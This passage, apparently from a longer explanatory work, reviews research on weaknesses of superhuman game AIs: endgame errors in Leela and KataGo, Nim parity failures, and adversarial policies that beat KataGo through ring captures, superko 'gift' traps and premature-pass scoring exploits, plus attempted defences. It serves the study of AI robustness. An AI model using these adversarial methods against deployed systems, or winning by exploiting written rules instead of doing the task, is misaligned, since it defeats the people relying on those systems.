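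The rise from four pieces to five may not continue to 32. The five-piece figure comes from a single ending, which Haque chose partly because it is hard for people. The audits also give every legal position equal weight, while a real game reaches only positions that the players' choices lead to. Moves that change the result could be rarer in an opening or middlegame than in a sharp endgame, because many moves may keep a draw, or they could be more common, because the search can't reach the end of the game.

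The endgame audits show that a program can have excellent match results and still make mistakes in simple positions. Leela has also missed forced mates with more pieces on the board. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) shows a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela in which White could force mate in five moves. Leela searched more than a million positions without finding it. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the forced mate in Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed endgame.

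In Go, solvers can find exact solutions to some late endgames, in which walls of safe stones divide the board into separate areas. They analyse each area on its own and then combine the results. Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 composed problems of this kind, in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58 percent of them, and in 74 percent with 100 visits. The rate rose further with longer searches, then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo failed to find the only winning move in more than 200,000 visits.

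KataGo typically had difficulty with long corridors of almost equal value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. A professional could lose half a point in the same way, and the composers designed the problems to be hard. On 126 mostly easier positions, taken from perfect play of nine such problems, KataGo's success rate with 100 visits was 98 percent. But a game requires a series of correct moves. When KataGo played on from these positions against the exact solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 91 percent of the games.

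### Connect Four and Chomp

Small games let researchers check every move a program makes. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, but the best defence delays it until the 41st of 42 discs. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

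Kong and colleagues also trained a second version of each program with help from an exact solver. They added a term to the training loss,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}+\mathcal L_{\text{value}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ is large when the network gives the solver's best moves a low probability. The search and the self-play games worked as before. Each version then played 60 games against itself:

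| Game | Moves matching the solver, plain | With solver's help | Games without a miss, plain | With solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 0 | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 | 0 |

In Chomp, every miss turns a winning position into a losing one. In Connect Four, a move also counts as a miss if it wins more slowly or loses sooner than necessary, so the plain program's 21 percent can't be compared with Leela's error rates.

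In one of the plain program's Connect Four games, the first player opened near the edge and turned a won position into a lost one. The second player's mistake then made the position a draw, and the first player's next mistake made it lost again. The second player made it a draw once more and then made a losing move. These five moves changed the result under perfect play, and three more counted as misses only because of speed. The first player won, as with perfect play from the start, so the result doesn't show any of these mistakes. Over all 60 games, the player to move was in a lost position 814 times and went on to win 117 of those times. In training, AlphaZero's method would have labelled those 117 positions as wins.

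The solver's help reduced the mistakes but didn't produce perfect players. In Connect Four, the first mistake came on average around the sixth move instead of the second. In 10×11 Chomp, the program that made no mistakes in its own games matched the solver in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves, because it had learned to play the positions that its own good play leads to.

Kong and colleagues call the plain programs strong, but they report no matches against outside opponents. They also trained the programs for only 14,000 games of Connect Four and 7,000 on each Chomp board, so more training might have removed some of the misses.

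### Nim and the problem of parity

Zhou and Riis chose Nim, a game whose perfect strategy can be stated in a few lines. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move is in a losing position exactly when every column has an even number of ones.

Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

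| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves two and makes every column even.

The *parity* of a count is whether it is odd or even. Parity is hard to learn from examples because partial information doesn't help. Someone who sees all but one of the ones and zeros in a column can only guess its parity. In chess or Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

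Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its evaluation of which side was winning was correct in 90 percent of positions with five heaps, just over 60 percent with six, and about half with seven, which is no better than chance. Seven-heap Nim has only 645,120 positions, few enough to store in a small table. In the example above, the five-heap program gave a 97 percent probability to taking eight counters, which is a losing move. A search of 65,536 simulations visited the winning move only once.

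However, the five-heap program opened correctly. Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best result from the opening position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position. They measured progress towards being a champion by the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions, but that rating can rise without perfect play from the opening.

### Is the network to blame?

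These failures might come from the type of network rather than from self-play. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which reads the counters one after another, so it treats the same heaps in a different order as a different input. They tried no other type of network, but they did replace it with a lookup table that stores each position separately. In five-heap Nim the table chose correct moves about twice as often as the network, so the network was a large part of the problem in choosing moves. The table's evaluations were no better than the network's.

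They also tested the network on a version of Nim in which each player owns some of the heaps, and it learned perfect play within ten rounds of training. This result is weaker evidence about parity than they suggest, because the best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, which makes the game easier in almost every way.

Zhou and Riis cite neural networks with hand-set weights that compute parity perfectly, so the difficulty lies in learning it from noisy game results. The Chomp experiments support this. The same network that missed more than half the winning moves on the 10×11 board found all of them in its own games once it had exact targets to learn from.

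Zhou and Riis expect the problem to extend to all *impartial* games, in which both players have the same moves available, because each is provably equivalent to Nim. Chomp is impartial, but the plain program found every winning move in the sample games that Kong and colleagues published for 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On a square board, the first player can leave two equal arms and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. A network can learn this without calculating parities, so equivalence to Nim doesn't by itself make a game hard to learn.

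### Using learned estimates in exact proofs

An unreliable network can still help produce an exact proof if a search checks every reply that matters. A bad estimate then slows the search but can't make the result wrong.

*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes a solver for 7×7 killall-Go, in which Black starts with two stones and has to capture every white stone, while White wins by keeping any group alive. The solver is built on AlphaZero's training method, but its network estimates how much work it will take to prove a win for White from each position, rather than who will win. The solver first tries the moves that look easiest to prove. During a proof, it keeps retraining the network on the part of the game it is working on, because estimates learned from ordinary play may be poor in the unusual positions that a proof has to cover.

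The solver proved that White wins after several three-move openings. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still describes a White win in the whole game as a belief held by many Go experts.

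## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

As in large poker games, researchers can't calculate a best response to a Go program, but they can train an opponent to look for one. They keep the Go program, the *victim*, fixed and reward a second program, the *adversary*, only for beating it. The adversary's way of playing is called an *adversarial policy*. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed how badly a victim can fail, using simulated robots that had learned to play against each other.

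### A robot that wins by lying down

In one of the games Gleave and colleagues studied, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47 percent of games. The researchers then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the runner's training. The new blocker never stands up. It drops to the floor in a contorted position, the runner falls over without any contact, and the blocker wins 86 percent of games.

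A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1 percent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the runner's losses to the adversary. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by always reporting a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99 percent of games but did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78 percent. The adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed, and observing the blocker helped the runner against normal opponents.

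These robots were far from expert, and a small error can topple a humanoid. Go is a harder test of the method because the best programs are superhuman and look ahead before they move, so they may catch a mistake before playing it.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network available in 2022. KataGo is public, so they could run this network on any position, but they did not use its weights to build the adversary. The adversary could also practise against older KataGo networks, which the project publishes. In a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so KataGo couldn't learn from its losses.

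The adversary started from random play, with a small network that needs about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It trained much as KataGo did, but learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

AlphaGo Zero's search uses its own network for both sides, which makes sense when a program plays itself. The adversary's search instead samples KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. Suppose a move sets a trap, and KataGo's network gives a 90 percent probability to the reply that loses and 10 percent to the reply that wins. A search that assumes the best reply gives the move a value of −1. The adversary's search gives it a value of $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$ and is likely to play it.

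This shortcut ignores KataGo's own search. Simulating that search in full would be more accurate, but against a victim using 4,096 visits per move it would take about 4,096 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues tried the more accurate method on five positions in which the adversary had made a mistake that lost a won game. With enough simulated search, the adversary found the right move in all five.

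A beginner that loses every game learns little from the results, so the adversary trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. It first played an early network without search and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, Wang and colleagues increased that network's search in steps, eventually to 131,072 visits per move, and raised the required win rate to 75 percent. KataGo's extra training targets, such as which player owns each point at the end of the game, also let the adversary learn from games it lost.

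The whole run took about 2,223 GPU-days. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881, so the attack used at most 14 percent as much computation. The adversary then played the ordinary version of KataGo, using 600 visits per move itself:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

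(An earlier adversary had exploited the scoring rules, so Wang and colleagues closed that loophole in the victim while they trained this one.)

A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the largest searches on many parallel threads, which tends to make a search of a given size somewhat weaker. The last two win rates also come from only 50 games each, so each has a typical chance error of 5 or 6 percentage points. Even allowing for both limitations, more search clearly doesn't make KataGo safe.

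If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's average result against KataGo at 4,096 visits is +0.946. If the adversary played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

### The ring

The attack depends on the rule for capturing stones. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A threatened group can often escape by connecting to a safe group or by capturing some of the stones around it.

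The adversary first places a small group that looks certain to die. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary gradually builds a wall around the outside, so the ring has enemy stones on both sides. KataGo could still save the ring, often with an easy move, but it evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. The adversary then fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it, and the loss is too large for KataGo to recover.

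In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves to do it. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 percent for most of a game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

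Search often fails to help because the fatal mistake comes several moves before the capture. Until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. The adversary also learned to set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The average was 6.4 for an earlier version of the adversary playing against KataGo with 1,600 visits.

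Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on ten positions in which it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

KataGo's occasional wins against the adversary don't show that KataGo had detected the threat. Wang and colleagues examined ten of these wins, and in every one KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured those stones immediately or on its next turn but played badly.

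### How weak is the adversary?

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search was at a disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict people's moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

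The results form a cycle in which the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the novice. This fits poorly with the spinning-top hypothesis, which says that cycles become rare among the strongest players. If these were the only three players in the table, Nash clustering would put the novice in the same cluster as KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues could hardly have found such a cycle in the Go programs they sampled, because those programs played on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and Wang and colleagues' adversary made rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12×12.

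### Other programs and other attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still simulated KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves. The win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

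People were much better at adapting the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up rings without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, he had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

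Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness isn't limited to one set of weights or one memorised sequence of moves. But these programs all learned in broadly similar ways, so the results are weak evidence about programs built by other methods.

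Timbers and colleagues independently attacked DeepMind's reproduction of AlphaZero, using the learned best response method that they also applied to poker. Their adversary won only about 20 percent of its games when they trained it directly against AlphaZero at the full 800 simulations per move. They then trained it in stages, raising AlphaZero's simulations from one to 800, and reported a win rate of around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues instead read the published chart as showing 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 simulations, which is still far above 20 percent.

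Timbers and colleagues also attacked a variant of AlphaZero whose evaluation was trained to match its own forecasts 25 moves later, a form of TD learning. This variant won about 77 percent of its games against the standard version. But the adversary, trained without stages, won 40 percent of its games against the variant and 20 percent against the standard version. Both figures are lower bounds on how often an adversary could win, so a better attack could show that the standard version is more vulnerable.

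The AlphaZero reproduction is weaker evidence about superhuman play than KataGo is, because nobody had tested it against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of results against other programs. The estimates ranged from roughly the level of the top 300 human players to slightly better than the best, depending on the chain.

### Why does KataGo misjudge rings?

Rings are rare in ordinary play, so KataGo had little training on them. If the network wrongly rates rings as safe, neither side in self-play is likely to attack one, and few game results will correct the error. Later KataGo networks that were trained on ring positions did much better against the original adversary, which supports this explanation.

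Strange play alone isn't enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple opponents, including one that played random moves near the edge and one that mirrored KataGo's moves. Each won very rarely, if at all, against the version of KataGo that the adversary had trained against.

Rarity explains why KataGo didn't correct the mistake, but not why it judges rings to be safe in the first place. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network counts the same stones more than once. Information about a group spreads from point to point as it passes through the network's layers. In a ring, it can travel all the way round to where it began, and the network may then count those stones again. It might therefore treat a ring with four liberties as if it had eight. Wang and colleagues reported this idea but did not test the double counting itself. KataGo also receives liberty counts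 as an input, so the explanation would need to account for why the network misjudges the ring despite having them.

Researchers tested whether the ring shape matters. In two positions, they broke the ring by swapping the colour of one stone or of a neighbouring pair. This didn't change the best move or which groups would live or die, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the intact and broken versions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself misleads the networks, though any fault specific to rings could produce the same result.

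Wang and colleagues then looked inside the network, which has about 40 layers of 256 *channels*, each holding one number for every point on the board. When they compared an intact ring with a broken one, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels had changed in a later KataGo network that had been trained on rings. In a control position where the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect.

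These channels clearly respond to rings, but that doesn't prove they cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change. They also found that the older and newer networks began to differ strongly around layer 21, so the problem may start before layer 26.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits per move would be rated about 4,500, on a scale where the best human at the time was rated 3,845. By the Elo formula, KataGo would win about 98 percent of games against that player. The estimate starts from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four top professionals and links KataGo to ELF through games between programs. It therefore assumes that results are transitive. The adversary's results show that this assumption can fail badly, though it may still be reasonable for opponents who play ordinary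 Go.

A human expert who knows about rings can beat KataGo almost every time, which is a reason not to call it superhuman. The attack was arguably unfair, since the adversary practised for about a million games against an opponent that couldn't learn, while a professional who lost a ring would watch out for the next one. But programs in use are usually fixed too, as Gleave and colleagues point out, so KataGo's inability to learn from its losses is a real disadvantage. Nobody has trained an adversary for a million games against one human, so we don't know what weaknesses that would reveal. However, human players learn early on to avoid the mistake KataGo makes.

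A match in July 2026 measured KataGo's ordinary strength more directly. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, but Korean and Chinese reports state it. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones gave Shin a starting lead of about 17 points.

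Shin lost the first game heavily. He won the second by 4.5 points and became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't search during his turns. He tried to protect his initial lead by avoiding complicated fights. In the second game, he played a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

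Three games are too few to say exactly how large a handicap would make the contest even. If each side had an equal chance in every game, Shin would win the series half the time. But the result is consistent with KataGo being considerably stronger than the best human in ordinary play. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, quoted by 观察者网, noted that KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals with the same handicap.

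Shin narrowly won his series against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, beat an earlier KataGo-based program after giving it nine stones. Shin had to keep his lead by playing good Go, so his match is evidence of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Pelrine only needed the program to make one large mistake, which he knew how to induce.

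## Can the weakness in Go programs be trained away?

KataGo's training games had contained few rings, so the obvious repair is to add more. Its developer, David Wu, started doing this in December 2022, within weeks of the first report of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others. A program may learn to beat one adversary and still lose to another, so they froze each defended program and trained new adversaries against it, using the method of Wang and colleagues.

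### What would count as a repair

Tseng and colleagues call a program *human robust* if nobody can make it lose a game that an ordinary player would have saved. In their definition, an imaginary observer who knows how the game will go picks the moments at which a person takes over from the program. The program isn't human robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally turn the loss into a win. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky escapes. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which could spoil an attack by accident.

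*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation anyone needs to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Researchers can only put an upper limit on it, because a cheaper attack may always exist. For an adversary that wins half its games, the limit can't exceed the program's own training cost, since a copy of the program would win half. The original attack brought the limit down to about 10 percent of KataGo's training cost. (Wang and colleagues' figure of at most 14 percent used a lower estimate of that cost.)

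*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. One can compare this with how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### Starting training games from rings

Wu defended KataGo by starting some of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. These made up 0.08 percent of games at first. KataGo played both sides to the end and learned from the results which rings survive. As Go players online found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

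This worked against the original adversary. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the May 2023 network beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search. But Wang and colleagues continued the adversary's training against that network, and it soon began to win again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. The appendices to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the full version of their paper, give the costs:

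| KataGo network | Cost of the ring attack in GPU-days | Attack's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 2,223 | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 75% | 56% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attack that beat the December network. The next adversary switched to a larger, oblong ring and won more often. KataGo had not necessarily become easier to beat, because each win rate comes from a single attack, and a better attack might have beaten the December network more often.

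Each GPU-day total includes the training of the earlier adversary from which the new one started. The attack on the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, but 3,378 of these had already gone into the previous year's adversary, so the attackers needed only 293 more. KataGo's training had used about 18,400 GPU-days since the defence began, although nearly all of that went into ordinary games.

### The gift attack

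To look for other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues also started from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to make rings. After training against the December 2023 network, it used a different trick, which they call the *gift attack*. It won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, eight times the search they estimate KataGo needs for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 6 percent as much computation as training the network.

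KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but doing so would restore an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary has arranged the stones so that when KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to similar shapes in real games. These are fairly common, but the moves usually come in a different order and the shape is harmless. The network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes, so it seems to have learned that the shape is always harmless. The trick is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search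 usually finds it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. This method requires no hand-written positions, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

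After each round of defence, KataGo beat the latest adversary more than 95 percent of the time with 256 visits. It rarely reached 100 percent, although the adversary's play was otherwise very poor. KataGo also still beat the older adversaries, and the new adversaries still beat older versions of KataGo. The contest therefore made some progress rather than just cycling as in rock-paper-scissors.

Yet the adversary trained in the ninth round won 59 percent of its games against the final KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Its training had used 26 percent as much computation as the network's. Every adversary in the series attacked a ring. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person would defend against all of them in much the same way. KataGo learned to handle one kind of ring after another without learning a general defense.

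An outside attacker wouldn't have the intermediate networks to practise against, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary without them. It started from the same early version as the gift attack, one that didn't yet attack rings, but it still ended up attacking them. Training it took 5 percent of the compute used to train the network, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, and further training didn't help.

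The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the network from before the nine rounds won 66 percent of its games against the final one, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

### Changing the network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to rings use convolutional networks, which pass information across the board from point to point. Wu describes this process in explaining why KataGo misjudges rings. In a transformer, any point can take in information directly from any other.

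Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a transformer designed for images, from scratch by self-play. They judge that with 32,768 visits per move, it is about as strong as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never faced the new program, won 2.5 percent of games when the program used 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78 percent, even though the program used 65,536 visits.

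This is good evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. It is weaker evidence about how a transformer as strong as KataGo would do, because the program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, less than 3 percent of the 2022 KataGo network's total. The attack also took more compute than training its victim, with about 409 GPU-days of extra training on top of the 2,223 for the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

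*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, first posted in 2024, describes ResTNet, a network of ten convolutional blocks in which three, spaced through the network, are replaced with transformer blocks. This network and the unmodified convolutional one both learned from a million games by strong human players. Each then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of its 720 games, and ResTNet lost 24 percent.

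ResTNet also predicted more accurately which stones in a ring would survive, so it probably evaluates rings better. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. The vision transformer beat the original adversary nearly every time, then lost most of its games once the adversary was trained against it. ResTNet's 24 percent may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

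### Does self-play explore too narrowly?

With convolution largely ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. It may learn a way of deciding which groups are safe that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

KataGo's developer adds that fights around rings vary enormously. The ring may be large or small, the group inside it may be dead, alive or unsettled, and the ring may be racing another group outside to see which runs out of liberties first. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. What it learns there doesn't carry over well to rings. An adversary needs only one kind of ring that works and gains little by finding others, so training against it leaves most of the other kinds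 uncorrected.

Ju and colleagues' experiment suggests that the rarity of rings in the training games matters more than self-play itself. Their convolutional network learned only from human games, where rings are presumably also rare, and it lost most of its games to the original adversary. However, it was much weaker than KataGo's best networks and may have lost some of those games for other reasons.

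A direct test would be to train Go programs by different methods, using similar amounts of computation, and then attack them all. Tseng and colleagues suggest three approaches but tested none of them. Two are training methods that might discover rings during training: PSRO, which trains against a growing population of strategies, and the method behind DeepNash. The third is to let a program learn during its games against the adversary, so that the attacker could no longer practise against an opponent that never changes.

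### How much did the defences achieve?

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Before them, the adversary won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 percent of its games at 65,536 visits per move. The two adversaries trained separately from the series could not beat the network from the nine rounds when it used many visits per move, although the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at that level of search. Defending against a known attack also takes little compute compared with finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, particularly if researchers find faster ways to produce them.

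Measured by exploitability, some of these results look like complete successes. The adversaries' win rates of 27 percent and, after nine rounds, 42 percent do not show that KataGo is exploitable, because a copy of KataGo would win half its games. The 56 percent win rate against the May 2024 network puts that network's exploitability at 0.12 or more, by the same calculation that gave at least 0.946 for the original attack.

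The defended networks do much worse on human robustness. They all fail the test, including those that win most of their games against the adversary. A copy of KataGo wins by playing superhuman Go, but the ring adversaries win by setting a trap that an amateur can avoid almost every time. The amateur only has to capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. An amateur can avoid the gift attack even more easily, by not offering the two stones.

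### Where matters stand in 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to work on its blind spots. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specialised networks, warns that one network posted in April 2025 might lack some of the fixes the developers were still adding to the main series that year. It also notes that Go networks in general, and small ones especially, are relatively weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races. Rings usually involve both.

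In July 2026 KataGo released its first version to support transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks. By mid-September the project was using transformers for self-play. These networks have been trained far more than Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, so they may cope better with rings. However, the developers reported no tests against ring attacks in their 2025 and 2026 announcements, and no published attack targets a network newer than the one from May 2024.

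Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who once lost to AlphaGo, said in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026), he said in a livestream that people can win by playing like fools, even after giving the program nine stones. He credited researchers who had set very weak programs against strong ones. His claim matches what Pelrine had already done against an older KataGo-based program, but Ke reported no games against the new transformers.

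KataGo's ratings can't answer the question either. The project calculates them from games between KataGo networks, and such opponents rarely build rings.

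## Can a program get the win without playing well?

The ring attacks beat KataGo by capturing a large group of stones, which any Go player would accept as a real win. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a different adversary, whose wins are harder to accept because it got KataGo to end the game too soon and then won on the scoring.

As mathematics, the rules of these games give every finished game exactly one result, so nobody can cheat it. But a program trains on rules that somebody wrote down and turned into software. It can win without playing well if the written rules differ from the game people mean to play, or if the software has a fault.

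### Winning by passing

A game of Go ends when the two players pass one after the other. Human players then agree which stones are *dead* (their owner couldn't save them from capture) and remove them before counting. Programs playing each other need a rule that works without agreement. Many use the Tromp-Taylor rules, described on John Tromp's web page *The game of Go*. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points in areas that touch only their stones. Dead stones stay on the board and count for their owner.

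The adversary takes a corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters a few hopeless stones there. KataGo passes without capturing them all, the adversary passes too, and the game is over. Suppose the adversary, playing Black, owns a corner of 80 points and has 10 stray stones elsewhere. KataGo has 60 stones around a single connected area of 211 empty points, plus the usual bonus for White, here 6.5 points:

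| Scoring | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor | 80 + 10 = 90 | 60 + 6.5 = 66.5 | Black by 23.5 |
| After removing dead stones | 80 | 60 + 221 + 6.5 = 287.5 | White by 207.5 |

Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the stray stones cost KataGo the whole empty area, because it now touches both colours.

Wang and colleagues trained this *pass-adversary* against KataGo's network without search. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games after 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13 percent of the GPU time used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points, one move before losing by an average of 86.

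Wang and colleagues suspect that such positions rarely came up in KataGo's self-play. The adversary's network, which trained on them constantly, predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to evaluate them.

A little search also defeats the trick, since KataGo only has to check what happens if both sides pass. With 8 visits per move, it lost 15 percent of games to the ordinary adversary and 88 percent to a version that simulated KataGo's search exactly. With 16 visits, it lost 8 percent even to that version, and with 32 or more, the attack stopped working.

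The adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows one of the researchers beating it by 314.5 and 253.5 points. Some untrained programs also won because of how the games were scored. One that placed stones at random near the edge won 45 percent of its games as White against the same network. An older KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a program that played random moves all over the board.

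### Did KataGo really lose?

In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several people objected that KataGo would have won the published games under the rules humans use. One argued that KataGo had done what its users want by stopping once the game was decided.

Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained with and was set to use. Its network receives the current rules as an input, and no ruleset was more common in its training than the version of Tromp-Taylor used in these games. KataGo's developer estimated that version's share of the training at a few percent, rising to perhaps 20 percent. KataGo has options that make it pass earlier to suit human opponents, but the researchers had switched them off.

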